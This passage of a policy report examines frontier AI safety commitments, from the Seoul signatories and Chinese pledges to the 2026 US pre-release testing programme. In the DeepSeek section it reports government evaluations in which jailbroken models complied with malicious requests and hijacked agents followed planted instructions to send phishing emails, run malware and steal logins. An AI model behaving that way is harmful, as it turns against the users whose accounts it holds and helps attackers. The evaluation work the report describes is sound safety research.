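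The first four of those six are the companies that the Future of Life Institute criticised for retreating from their pledges to pause. The institute objected to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, and METR's index shows four later revisions.

The Seoul text allows revisions if the company explains them. But its promise to stop does not depend on what competitors do, so a framework that adds such a condition is hard to reconcile with it. A company could reply that it has only changed its view of which risks are intolerable. Because the text leaves that judgement to the company, a breach is very difficult to prove.

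In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the wording of all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without waiting for the science to mature.

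These scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they did, and they don't measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, which ask for much less than nuclear regulators do. Some of the findings do bear directly on the commitments. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most reserved discretion over important steps, with phrases such as "may consider". Several measured their own risk against that of competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any one company appearing to lower its own.

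Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. Of their findings, this comes closest to showing a breach, because the Seoul signatories promised to give reasons for changes. An outsider can check for this without judging how dangerous a model is, by comparing two versions of a framework and looking for the explanation.

### xAI: a new entrant that joined, and was then bought

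Elon Musk had recently founded xAI when the White House announced its first seven signatories. Ten months later the company signed the Seoul commitments, and its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, told the UK government there that they helped lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". A new company can thus be included if someone draws up a new list.

xAI met the Paris deadline only with a draft and finished its framework later in 2025. The document relies more heavily on numerical benchmark scores than most of the others. METR quotes a line in which xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which is a weak form of words for a promise. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment. They also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh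 in the index.

xAI has since merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, which is not a signatory. The Seoul text does not say what should happen in such a case. One could argue that the promise covers whatever the combined company does with frontier models, since it now owns the organisation that agreed. On a narrower reading the promise covers only the business called xAI, and a model that another part of SpaceX trained would fall outside it. Companies that merge normally take over each other's contracts, but the commitments are not a contract, and no court is likely to decide which reading is right.

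The official list cannot settle the question either, because its last update came before the merger. The Future of Life Institute still assesses xAI under its old name and records it as a signatory that has published a framework and is still implementing it. So outsiders have in practice continued to hold the business to its promise. In their summary, the reviewers criticise its evaluations and safety staff and do not mention its owner, so its fall in the index is not good evidence that the merger weakened that promise.

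The merger would matter much less under a criterion-based rule, because the rule would cover SpaceX as soon as it trained a model that met the criterion.

### Inflection: a signature after the staff had gone

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. Inflection signed the Seoul commitments two months later, so the British government counted the start-up among the world's "most significant" AI companies after it had lost most of the people who had made it one.

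When the commitments were announced, Reid Hoffman, Inflection's remaining co-founder, said the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework in France. It had not published one by December 2025. This broke its promise, but the breach is probably unimportant if the company was no longer training models near the frontier. Counting Inflection also slightly distorts the totals. Without it, 12 of 19 signatories had published frameworks, and a list with several such names would make compliance look worse than it is among the companies that matter.

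The researchers who left Inflection happened to join Microsoft, another signatory. Microsoft was already bound by the White House commitments, and it also signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework by early 2025. The researchers' new work therefore came under Microsoft's promises and thresholds rather than Inflection's. If they had joined a company that had made neither set of commitments, they could have continued the same research with no public commitment covering it.

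The same reasoning applies to models. If Microsoft had deployed a frontier model Inflection had trained, Microsoft's promises would have covered it, because the Seoul text applies to companies that develop or deploy such models. But if an unlisted company had taken over the model, Inflection's signature would not have bound that company.

### Two laboratories founded by people from OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, shortly after the Paris summit. Neither company is among the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments, on METR's list of published frameworks, or among the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index.

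Sutskever and Murati had both held senior posts at OpenAI, which had one of the earliest safety frameworks. The Seoul commitments bind organisations, so OpenAI's obligations did not pass to the companies the two founded. OpenAI also kept its models. Signatories promise to protect unreleased weights against insiders, so a departing researcher would have to defeat those protections to take a model. The commitments do not cover what researchers know about building the next model, which they take with them when they leave.

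It is harder to tell whether either company is a coverage gap, because that depends on whether it has, or is training, a model close to the frontier. Outsiders have few ways to find out when a company has released little. Safe Superintelligence said at its launch that it would make only one product, a safe superintelligence. A promise that took effect only on release would hardly affect a company with that plan. The Seoul commitments would affect it because they also cover development, so the public would learn something new from its signature.

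Safe Superintelligence did not yet exist in May 2024, but it was eight months old when the hosts added four companies the following February, and it was still not among them. It may have declined, or the hosts may have seen no reason to ask a company without a product. Thinking Machines Lab appeared after that update, and there has been no later round for it to join. Both companies may have good internal policies, but the public has no promise to judge them against.

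### Where the thirteen developers stood

Ten of the thirteen developers signed the Seoul commitments, compared with seven for the White House commitments. Eight of the ten have published a framework. The three that did not sign are all Chinese.

| Developer | Status | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed May 2024 | Published before signing |
| Anthropic | Signed May 2024 | Published before signing |
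| Google | Signed May 2024 | Published the same month |
| Meta | Signed May 2024 | Published by early 2025 |
| Microsoft | Signed May 2024 | Published by early 2025 |
| Amazon | Signed May 2024 | Published by early 2025 |
| Nvidia | Joined February 2025 | Published later in 2025 |
| xAI | Signed May 2024 | Draft by early 2025, final version later that year |
| Mistral | Signed May 2024 | None by July 2026 |
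| DeepSeek | Not on the list | None promised in Seoul |
| Alibaba | Not on the list | None promised in Seoul |
| Moonshot | Not on the list | None promised in Seoul |
| Zhipu | Signed May 2024 | None by July 2026 |

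## Chinese developers: one signatory in Seoul and a separate Chinese list

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. MiniMax, which makes language models and character-based chatbots, and 01.AI, which develops open-source models and is led by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, joined in February 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot have not signed.

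Alibaba and Tencent did not sign, but both had invested in companies that did. According to MLex, both backed MiniMax, and Tencent and companies in the Alibaba group backed Zhipu. These investments did not commit Alibaba to anything for its own Qwen models. By January 2025, Singer reports, Qwen 2.5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of benchmarks.

### Why most Chinese developers did not sign

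The creators of the Seoul commitments did approach Chinese companies, so a failure to invite them cannot explain the low Chinese turnout. Singer writes that the turnout "was not necessarily due to lack of interest", but he does not report what any company answered. The other explanations are conjecture, though some fit the facts better than others.

China's government signed the declaration at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 but did not join the ministerial statement in Seoul. Zhipu still signed the company commitments at the Seoul summit, and two more Chinese companies signed them nine months later. The government's decision may have discouraged Chinese companies from signing, but if so, only weakly.

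American export controls on advanced chips may also have discouraged Chinese companies from joining a Western initiative. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes export controls and blacklisting as the main Chinese grievance. Several people there argued that the shortage of computing power leaves laboratories with less for safety testing. But these conversations took place two years after the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted, so they are poor evidence about decisions made in May 2024.

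Small size is a reasonable explanation for the absence of DeepSeek and Moonshot in May 2024. It does not explain the absence of Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent or ByteDance, which were among the largest technology companies in China. Nor does it explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot were still missing in February 2025, when the hosts added two other Chinese start-ups.

Singer suggests that the Seoul commitments, which require companies to set red lines, might have looked too restrictive while Beijing was trying to show that its crackdown on technology companies was over. As another possible reason, he describes China's habit of launching a domestic version of an international initiative first, so that the idea has Chinese roots. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley declaration.

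Both suggestions fit what happened next. Seven months after Seoul, five of the six absentees signed a Chinese text that contained many of the same promises but no duty to stop. They were evidently willing to make safety promises in public. Because the Chinese text had neither the red lines nor the foreign hosts, it is impossible to tell from this which of the two they had objected to.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

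The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium of Chinese companies and research bodies, led the effort with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also guides the alliance. Although the promises are voluntary, the ministry's involvement gives them more weight. Singer points out that the alliance's working groups produced an industry pledge and recommendations in 2019 and 2020, which became the basis of binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

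The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) names 17 companies as the first to sign. The English version translates their legal names literally, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything". Besides the companies in the table, the signatories include Huawei, SenseTime, Ant Group, iFlytek and two state telecommunications companies.

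| Developer | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Signed May 2024 | Signed |
| MiniMax | Joined February 2025 | Signed |
| 01.AI | Joined February 2025 | Signed |
| DeepSeek | Not on the list | Signed |
| Alibaba | Not on the list | Signed |
| Baidu | Not on the list | Signed |
| Tencent | Not on the list | Signed |
| ByteDance | Not on the list | Signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine |
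| Moonshot | Not on the list | Not among the first 17 |

Of the thirteen developers compared in this report, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu signed the Chinese commitments. Moonshot did not sign in the first round. All the companies on the list are Chinese, so it also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and Mistral.

In January 2025, Singer could fairly say that most developers of powerful generative models had signed at least one of the two texts. Moonshot had signed neither, although he listed its latest reasoning model alongside DeepSeek's as a competitor to OpenAI's o1.

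### Comparing the two texts

The Chinese text has six commitments, on risk management, testing, data security, infrastructure, transparency and research. Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired it, and some of the wording is identical. The two texts differ most in what a company must do when it finds a serious danger.

A Seoul signatory has to define the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable, while a Chinese signatory promises to set "realistic safety risk baselines". The Chinese commitment does not define a baseline or specify which risks it should cover or whether anyone outside the company will see it. A company could comply by setting a baseline for offensive language and none for biological weapons.

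The Chinese text is stricter than the Seoul text on red-teaming in one respect. It requires tests before a company releases or updates a model, and it applies to AI models in general, whereas the Seoul text limits most duties to frontier models. A developer a year behind the leaders could not argue that its model was out of scope. But for large models, the Chinese text directs testing towards general reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law, and it does not mention weapons or cyberattacks. A company might test thoroughly for bad medical advice without checking whether its model could help someone culture a pathogen.

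Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by a fixed date. Signatories of the Chinese text promise to disclose their safety measures and to describe each model's capabilities, limitations and potential risks, which they can do in model documentation or a service agreement. The Chinese text sets no deadline and requires no single document that an outsider could identify as missing.

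The Chinese commitments do not require a company to hold back a dangerous model. Suppose DeepSeek found in testing that a new model gave a novice real help in making a biological weapon. Under the Chinese commitments, DeepSeek would have to follow its own process for reducing the risk and tell the public about the danger, but could then release the model. If it had signed the Seoul commitments and set a sensible threshold, it would have to hold the model back until its safeguards were good enough.

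Unlike the Seoul text, the Chinese text covers open-source work. Signatories must adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", which is relevant to DeepSeek and Alibaba because they publish their models' weights. The phrase could be read as requiring a developer to test whether users can easily strip out a model's safeguards, or only to put a warning on the download page.

### The revision of 2025 and the reporting so far

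CAICT and several partners presented a new version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, this time under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that represents China in international talks on AI safety. The new version adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, and a promise to assess and prevent the misuse of AI in high-risk situations. The full text is in 汪 (2025), *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

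The 2025 revision is closer to the Seoul commitments on misuse but further from them on loss of control. The 2024 version asked signatories to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, a phrase the 2025 version drops. The 2025 version still has no thresholds for intolerable risk and no duty to stop.

It is unclear who has agreed to the new version. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, call DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A reader commenting below the article disputes that, arguing that the 2025 text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed. The reader also says that DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed that July how they were carrying out the original promises. The IT之家 article doesn't list the signatories, but it mentions signatory companies with which CAICT would work on disclosure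 and testing. DeepSeek's reported absence is therefore weak evidence that it has changed its mind.

CAICT can partly check the promises because it tests models itself. In July 2025 it released safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Its tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but most of the published results are anonymous, so readers usually can't tell whose model failed. By contrast, no official body tests compliance with the Seoul commitments, but outsiders can see which companies have published a framework.

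According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the alliance later produced another set of commitments, on the safety of AI agents. Thirteen Chinese companies signed it.

### Rules that bind Chinese developers anyway

A Chinese company that is missing from a Western list must still obey many Chinese rules on AI. China has rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and has regulated generative AI services for the public since August 2023. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports on two sets of rules added in 2026. One restricts AI companions. The other, which ten government bodies issued on 2 April, requires companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees to review AI projects. The revised Cybersecurity Law also has a new clause on AI, but an earlier issue of AI Safety in China pointed out that the clause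 created no new legal requirements.

These rules apply to any developer that meets their criteria, so they cover Chinese developers more completely than either list of commitments does, but they are weak in their choice of risks. The Asia Society found that Chinese regulators still focus on information security and on keeping politically sensitive material out of AI output, and much less on catastrophic misuse or systems that escape human control. It also found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance. A company with that attitude will do what the regulator checks, so it is likely to neglect risks that the rules leave out.

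The Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion about Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek in July 2026, attributing their ratings largely to the Chinese regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own initiative.

### DeepSeek after R1

In May 2024 the Seoul hosts could easily defend leaving out DeepSeek, which was then an obscure start-up. The omission was much harder to defend in February 2025, when they added MiniMax and 01.AI but not DeepSeek. DeepSeek had signed the Chinese commitments in December 2024 and had since released R1. Singer also reports that China's premier, Li Qiang, had invited DeepSeek's chief executive to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report.

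It had still not published a safety framework by July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute gave it an F, with a score of 0.47 on a scale where an A is worth 4. It had scored 1.02 in the institute's December 2025 edition. Changes in the grading may explain part of the fall, since the institute had added two indicators on current harms, and Zhipu and Alibaba also lost points.

Most of the detailed public evidence about DeepSeek's models comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Its first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results on 19 public and private benchmarks.

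Two of the tests concerned safeguards. The first used a common *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing a request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The second tested *hijacking*, in which an attacker plants instructions where an AI agent will find them while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

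The 94 percent figure matters most for people who use the model without modifying it, including curious teenagers and careless criminals, who will find it easy to misuse. Better refusals would only slow down a skilled attacker, who can retrain the open weights. The hijacking result is more worrying for ordinary businesses, because the victim is whoever gave the agent access to a mailbox or a password.

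How much harm a compliant model can do also depends on its ability, and the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1 did. By these results, DeepSeek's models were easy to misuse but less useful to a serious attacker than the best American models would be without their safeguards.

CAISI is not a neutral source. It did the evaluation under a presidential plan that calls for assessments of "adversary" AI, and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the announcement to declare that American AI "dominates". The evaluation also covered the cost of using the models and how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, neither of which concerns severe risks. None of this makes the jailbreak figures wrong, but a test by a body with no stake in the competition between American and Chinese AI would be more persuasive.

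CAISI tested another open-weight DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed by then. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts it about eight months behind the frontier in overall capability.

Even if DeepSeek had signed in Seoul, it could have argued that this lag put V4 Pro outside the scope clause, and so outside the duty to stop. But eight months is a short time if a capability is dangerous. An American signatory might decide that a model is too helpful to hackers to release without filters. If the lag holds and is the same for hacking as for overall capability, anyone would be able to download a similar model within the year, and the filters would have delayed access only until then.

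### Moonshot and Kimi K3

The leading Chinese developer changes often. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025. By April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro was ahead, and in July Moonshot released Kimi K3. A host who wanted to add only the leading Chinese company to a list would have chosen Moonshot in the winter and DeepSeek in the spring.

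CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested K3 together and published the results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark in which a model must develop a working attack on a given software vulnerability. K3 scored 32 percent and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* described K3's result as a new high for open-weight models.

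The hardest level is *arbitrary code execution*, where the attacker can run any program on the target. K3 never reached it in 41 tasks involving V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest models in the comparison reached it in 20 of the 41 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. K3 did complete a simulated network attack in a separate exercise.

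These figures understate how useful K3 is to an ordinary attacker. The evaluators switched off the closed American models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models could do, but the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations during the tests. Someone without special access may therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

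The estimate of K3's overall ability is also less certain than usual. The way the model was hosted limited which tests the evaluators could run, and the estimate is based only on ExploitBench.

Moonshot released K3's weights after the evaluation. A signatory with a framework would have been expected to compare the test results with its thresholds before deciding whether to publish. Moonshot might well have released the weights anyway, because a model that fails all of the hardest tasks is some way from causing the severe harms covered by the Seoul commitments. But Moonshot had not signed in Seoul and was not among the first Chinese signatories, so it had made no promise under either list to explain its decision.

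The Kimi tests also show that a government can test models from a developer that has made it no commitments. This is easiest with open-weight models, since anyone can download them. But the evaluator can't see a model before its release or delay that release.

Moonshot's strained relations with Washington make an American invitation unlikely. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot in July of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips. He also accused it of improper *distillation*, which means training a model on the output of another developer's model. The same article reports that the White House nevertheless decided to leave open-weight models out of its new testing programme.

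### Whether the Chinese signatories behaved differently

Companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish a safety framework, a promise DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot never made. If signing changed how Chinese companies behaved, the effect should be easiest to see in which of them published one.

None of the three Chinese signatories appears to have fulfilled its Seoul commitments. Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that none had, and METR's count that December is consistent with that. This is the latest information on MiniMax and 01.AI, because the Future of Life Institute does not grade them.

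Sources conflict on whether Zhipu has published a framework. A Future of Life Institute sheet from November 2025 lists its framework as published, with implementation in progress. The institute's July 2026 report says the company has no published framework and recommends that it write one. The later report is more credible because it agrees with METR and Zhipu would have had little reason to withdraw a published framework. The sheet may reflect what Zhipu told the institute about its internal work, but that is a guess.

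The main Seoul promise was to publish a safety framework. The Chinese signatories have none, and neither do DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign. Of the 17 other signatories, 12 had published one by December 2025.

The institute's scores for July 2026 show little difference either. Zhipu has 0.88 points, Alibaba 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. Zhipu barely leads Alibaba, even though it was the only one of the three to sign the Seoul commitments or answer the institute's survey, both of which raise a developer's score slightly.

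Zhipu does seem to be the most open of the three. The institute calls it more transparent than its Chinese peers and says it has some useful arrangements for responding to incidents. Its openness could be an effect of signing, but it could equally be the reason Zhipu signed. The company may also have had commercial reasons to be open. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, becoming the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. Alibaba also has strengths. For example, it discloses more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

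Three companies are too few to show that signatures from Chinese developers are worthless, and Mistral and others broke the same promise. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory never signed the Seoul commitments, but in July 2025 it and the consultancy Concordia AI published the kind of framework for managing frontier risks that the commitments call for. They also published tests of Chinese and foreign models based on the framework. Elmgren and colleagues regard it as a significant step for Chinese risk evaluation.

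## The 2026 US testing programme and its exemption for open-weight models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme to test advanced AI models before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as continuing the White House commitments of 2023, with a new focus on cybersecurity and national security. The order selects models with a test instead of naming companies. But the test is secret, companies can decline to take part, and, according to press reports, officials have exempted every open-weight model.

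The White House abruptly postponed a draft nearly identical to the order in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The order, step by step

The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design the programme. It should work as follows:

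1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop classified benchmarks that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model passes the threshold. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for this decision while it is still working on the model.
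3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

The order counts the 30 days from the release to trusted partners, although several news reports described them as a period before public release. The public might therefore have to wait longer. The order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get help from covered models. These organisations could use the extra time to find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had the same model.

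The benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave real help with a biological weapon would fall below the threshold. Both the White House commitments and the Seoul frameworks, by contrast, address biological weapons.

The order also bars interpreting this section as authorising a mandatory licence or prior approval for new models. A developer may therefore refuse to take part, or release a model after a bad result. Levi and colleagues note that the order contains no penalties for refusing, but warn that a company that stays out might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner.

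Companies had a stronger reason to cooperate. In June the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had worked with officials on their security. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, adds that the government then worked closely with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that industry executives told the *Wall Street Journal* that bypassing the review would be risky. A developer that had seen Anthropic's models restricted might not feel entirely free to decline the review.

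The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so an open-weight model that passed the threshold would qualify as a covered frontier model. The agencies added the exemption two months later, in the framework they wrote to carry out the order.

### A framework for invited companies

The framework was finished by 3 August, but the White House did not publish it. The order classifies the threshold but not the framework, so many observers had expected to see the details. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

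Officials went through the framework with company staff at the White House on 4 August. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, a Reuters story, names Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI as participants, and Forlini adds Microsoft. Accounts differ on how many companies attended. Forlini mentions various smaller companies, and Yicai's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (2026) puts the total at more than ten. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of these conversations.

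Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security, without clearly defining "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

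The limit on employees' access could matter more than it seems. Nolan points out that companies often use their own models before release, and that many earlier proposals for AI governance barely covered this. A company that follows the reported rules would have to restrict some of that use for up to a month.

The invited companies know what the government is asking for. The order lets other developers ask the NSA whether their models are covered, but they have to ask without having read the framework. On 9 September, ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, wrote to Trump to urge him to publish it, arguing that a framework shared only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source laboratories. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute suggested that the White House could classify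 the benchmarks, to stop developers from preparing for them, and still publish the procedure (Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*).

At least two requests under the Freedom of Information Act seek the text. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed one, and Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), dated 7 August, contains another. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework or indicated when it might.

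### Who says open models are exempt

Several news organisations reported the exemption within about a day of the meeting, all from unnamed sources. Reuters cited two sources, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three, and Axios cited multiple people who knew about the meetings. The *Wall Street Journal* described an exemption for open models from American companies, while a Bloomberg story in *The Straits Times* reported that officials had said Chinese open-weight models would not face tests either.

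The exemption is very likely real because so many accounts match, though some of the reporters may have spoken to the same people. No official seems to have confirmed it on the record. The White House had no immediate comment when Bloomberg asked, according to NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests*. Remarks by Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, are consistent with the exemption but do not confirm it. He said at a conference in Las Vegas that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to support American work on it.

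The exact wording is also uncertain. According to Axios, the framework includes a line to the effect that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once developers have released them. This would allow testing before a developer publishes a model's weights. But the reported definition of a covered model includes only closed-source models, and it is unclear whether a model counts as closed while its weights are still private. Nolan found that even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model.

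Officials may not have meant the exemption to be permanent. According to Mitchell's sources, they told companies at the meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models later. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that open models could face review if their capabilities advanced suddenly. The administration does not appear to have announced such a change since.

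### Which difficulties justify an exemption

A programme built around a delay before release is hard to apply to open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can give a few banks access first and add more customers later. An open-weight developer may publish several versions of a model, and its users may publish modified ones, so there may be no single release for the government to review.

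This is a good reason not to test every modified copy, but it hardly justifies exempting the original model. Before the developer publishes the weights, the model sits on the developer's servers, where the government could test it like a closed one. American and British evaluators tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights, so this can be done in practice. Testing before release is also more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards.

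The second difficulty is that foreign developers need not volunteer. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He is probably right, but the difficulty arises because the developers are Chinese. A closed model from Alibaba would pose the same problem, and an American developer of open models, such as Nvidia, could take part as easily as OpenAI.

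CAISI can still test foreign open-weight models after their release, as it has with several Chinese ones. If it continues to do so, leaving their developers out of a voluntary programme does little harm. The exemption would do more harm if officials treated it as a reason to stop this testing.

Modification after release is the hardest of these problems to solve. Users can retrain a model to stop refusing, so tests of the original's refusals reveal little about the modified copies. But the order's benchmarks measure what a model can do, and testers can remove its refusals before measuring. They cannot foresee every improvement that users will make with further training or better tools. A lower threshold for open models could allow for some of those improvements, whereas an exemption leaves even the unmodified model untested.

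Dahlkamp and colleagues mention that open models do not yet match the top American ones. That would justify not testing most of them, but the threshold already excludes those models. The exemption therefore affects only open models that pass the threshold, which are the ones the government has most reason to test.

One could still defend the exemption as a way to spare open-weight developers a burden, since a small company may struggle to absorb a month's delay and pay for secure facilities. This defence is stronger if companies feel they have to take part in the programme. If participation is really voluntary, a developer that finds the review too burdensome can decline, and the exemption only takes away the option of being tested.

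Nolan found that some people in the industry thought companies trying to catch up with the leaders would benefit from facing fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models because these models seemed to have the government's approval.

### The dispute over covering open models

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. The Straits Times noted that the exemption was a setback for him. His position treats a dangerous capability the same way regardless of who has it or how they distribute it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this position, because it would subject the company's open-weight competitors to a burden that Anthropic already faces.

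A mandatory rule would cover American developers who do not volunteer, but it would do less about foreign ones. Congress could forbid companies in the United States to host or sell an untested model, but it could not stop a developer in Beijing from putting one online or a criminal elsewhere from downloading it.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that open-weight models were good for AI's long-term development and helped make it more secure. The security argument is usually about access. Outside researchers can examine an open model without asking its developer, and a hospital can use one to search its own software for weaknesses without sending the code to another company. Defenders can also keep using the model if the developer raises its prices or withdraws a service.

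These benefits are a strong argument against banning open models but a much weaker one against testing them. Researchers and hospitals would still get the weights after a 30-day review, unless the test result alarmed the developer enough to withhold them. In that case the government and the developer would have to weigh the benefit to defenders against the benefit to attackers, and the test result would help them do that.

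Nvidia also had a commercial interest, since it develops open-weight models and sells chips to people who run them. Mitchell reports that Huang met Trump, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the week before the closed meeting. The timing does not show that he obtained the exemption, and the administration had its own reasons to favour open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

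Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said that the exemption for open-weight models could help Chinese open-source companies. In a letter on the day of the meeting, five Democratic senators warned against opaque restrictions on American systems while Chinese alternatives seemed cheaper and more predictable. They wanted Congress to make testing of the most advanced American models permanent. In The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that a voluntary scheme for closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

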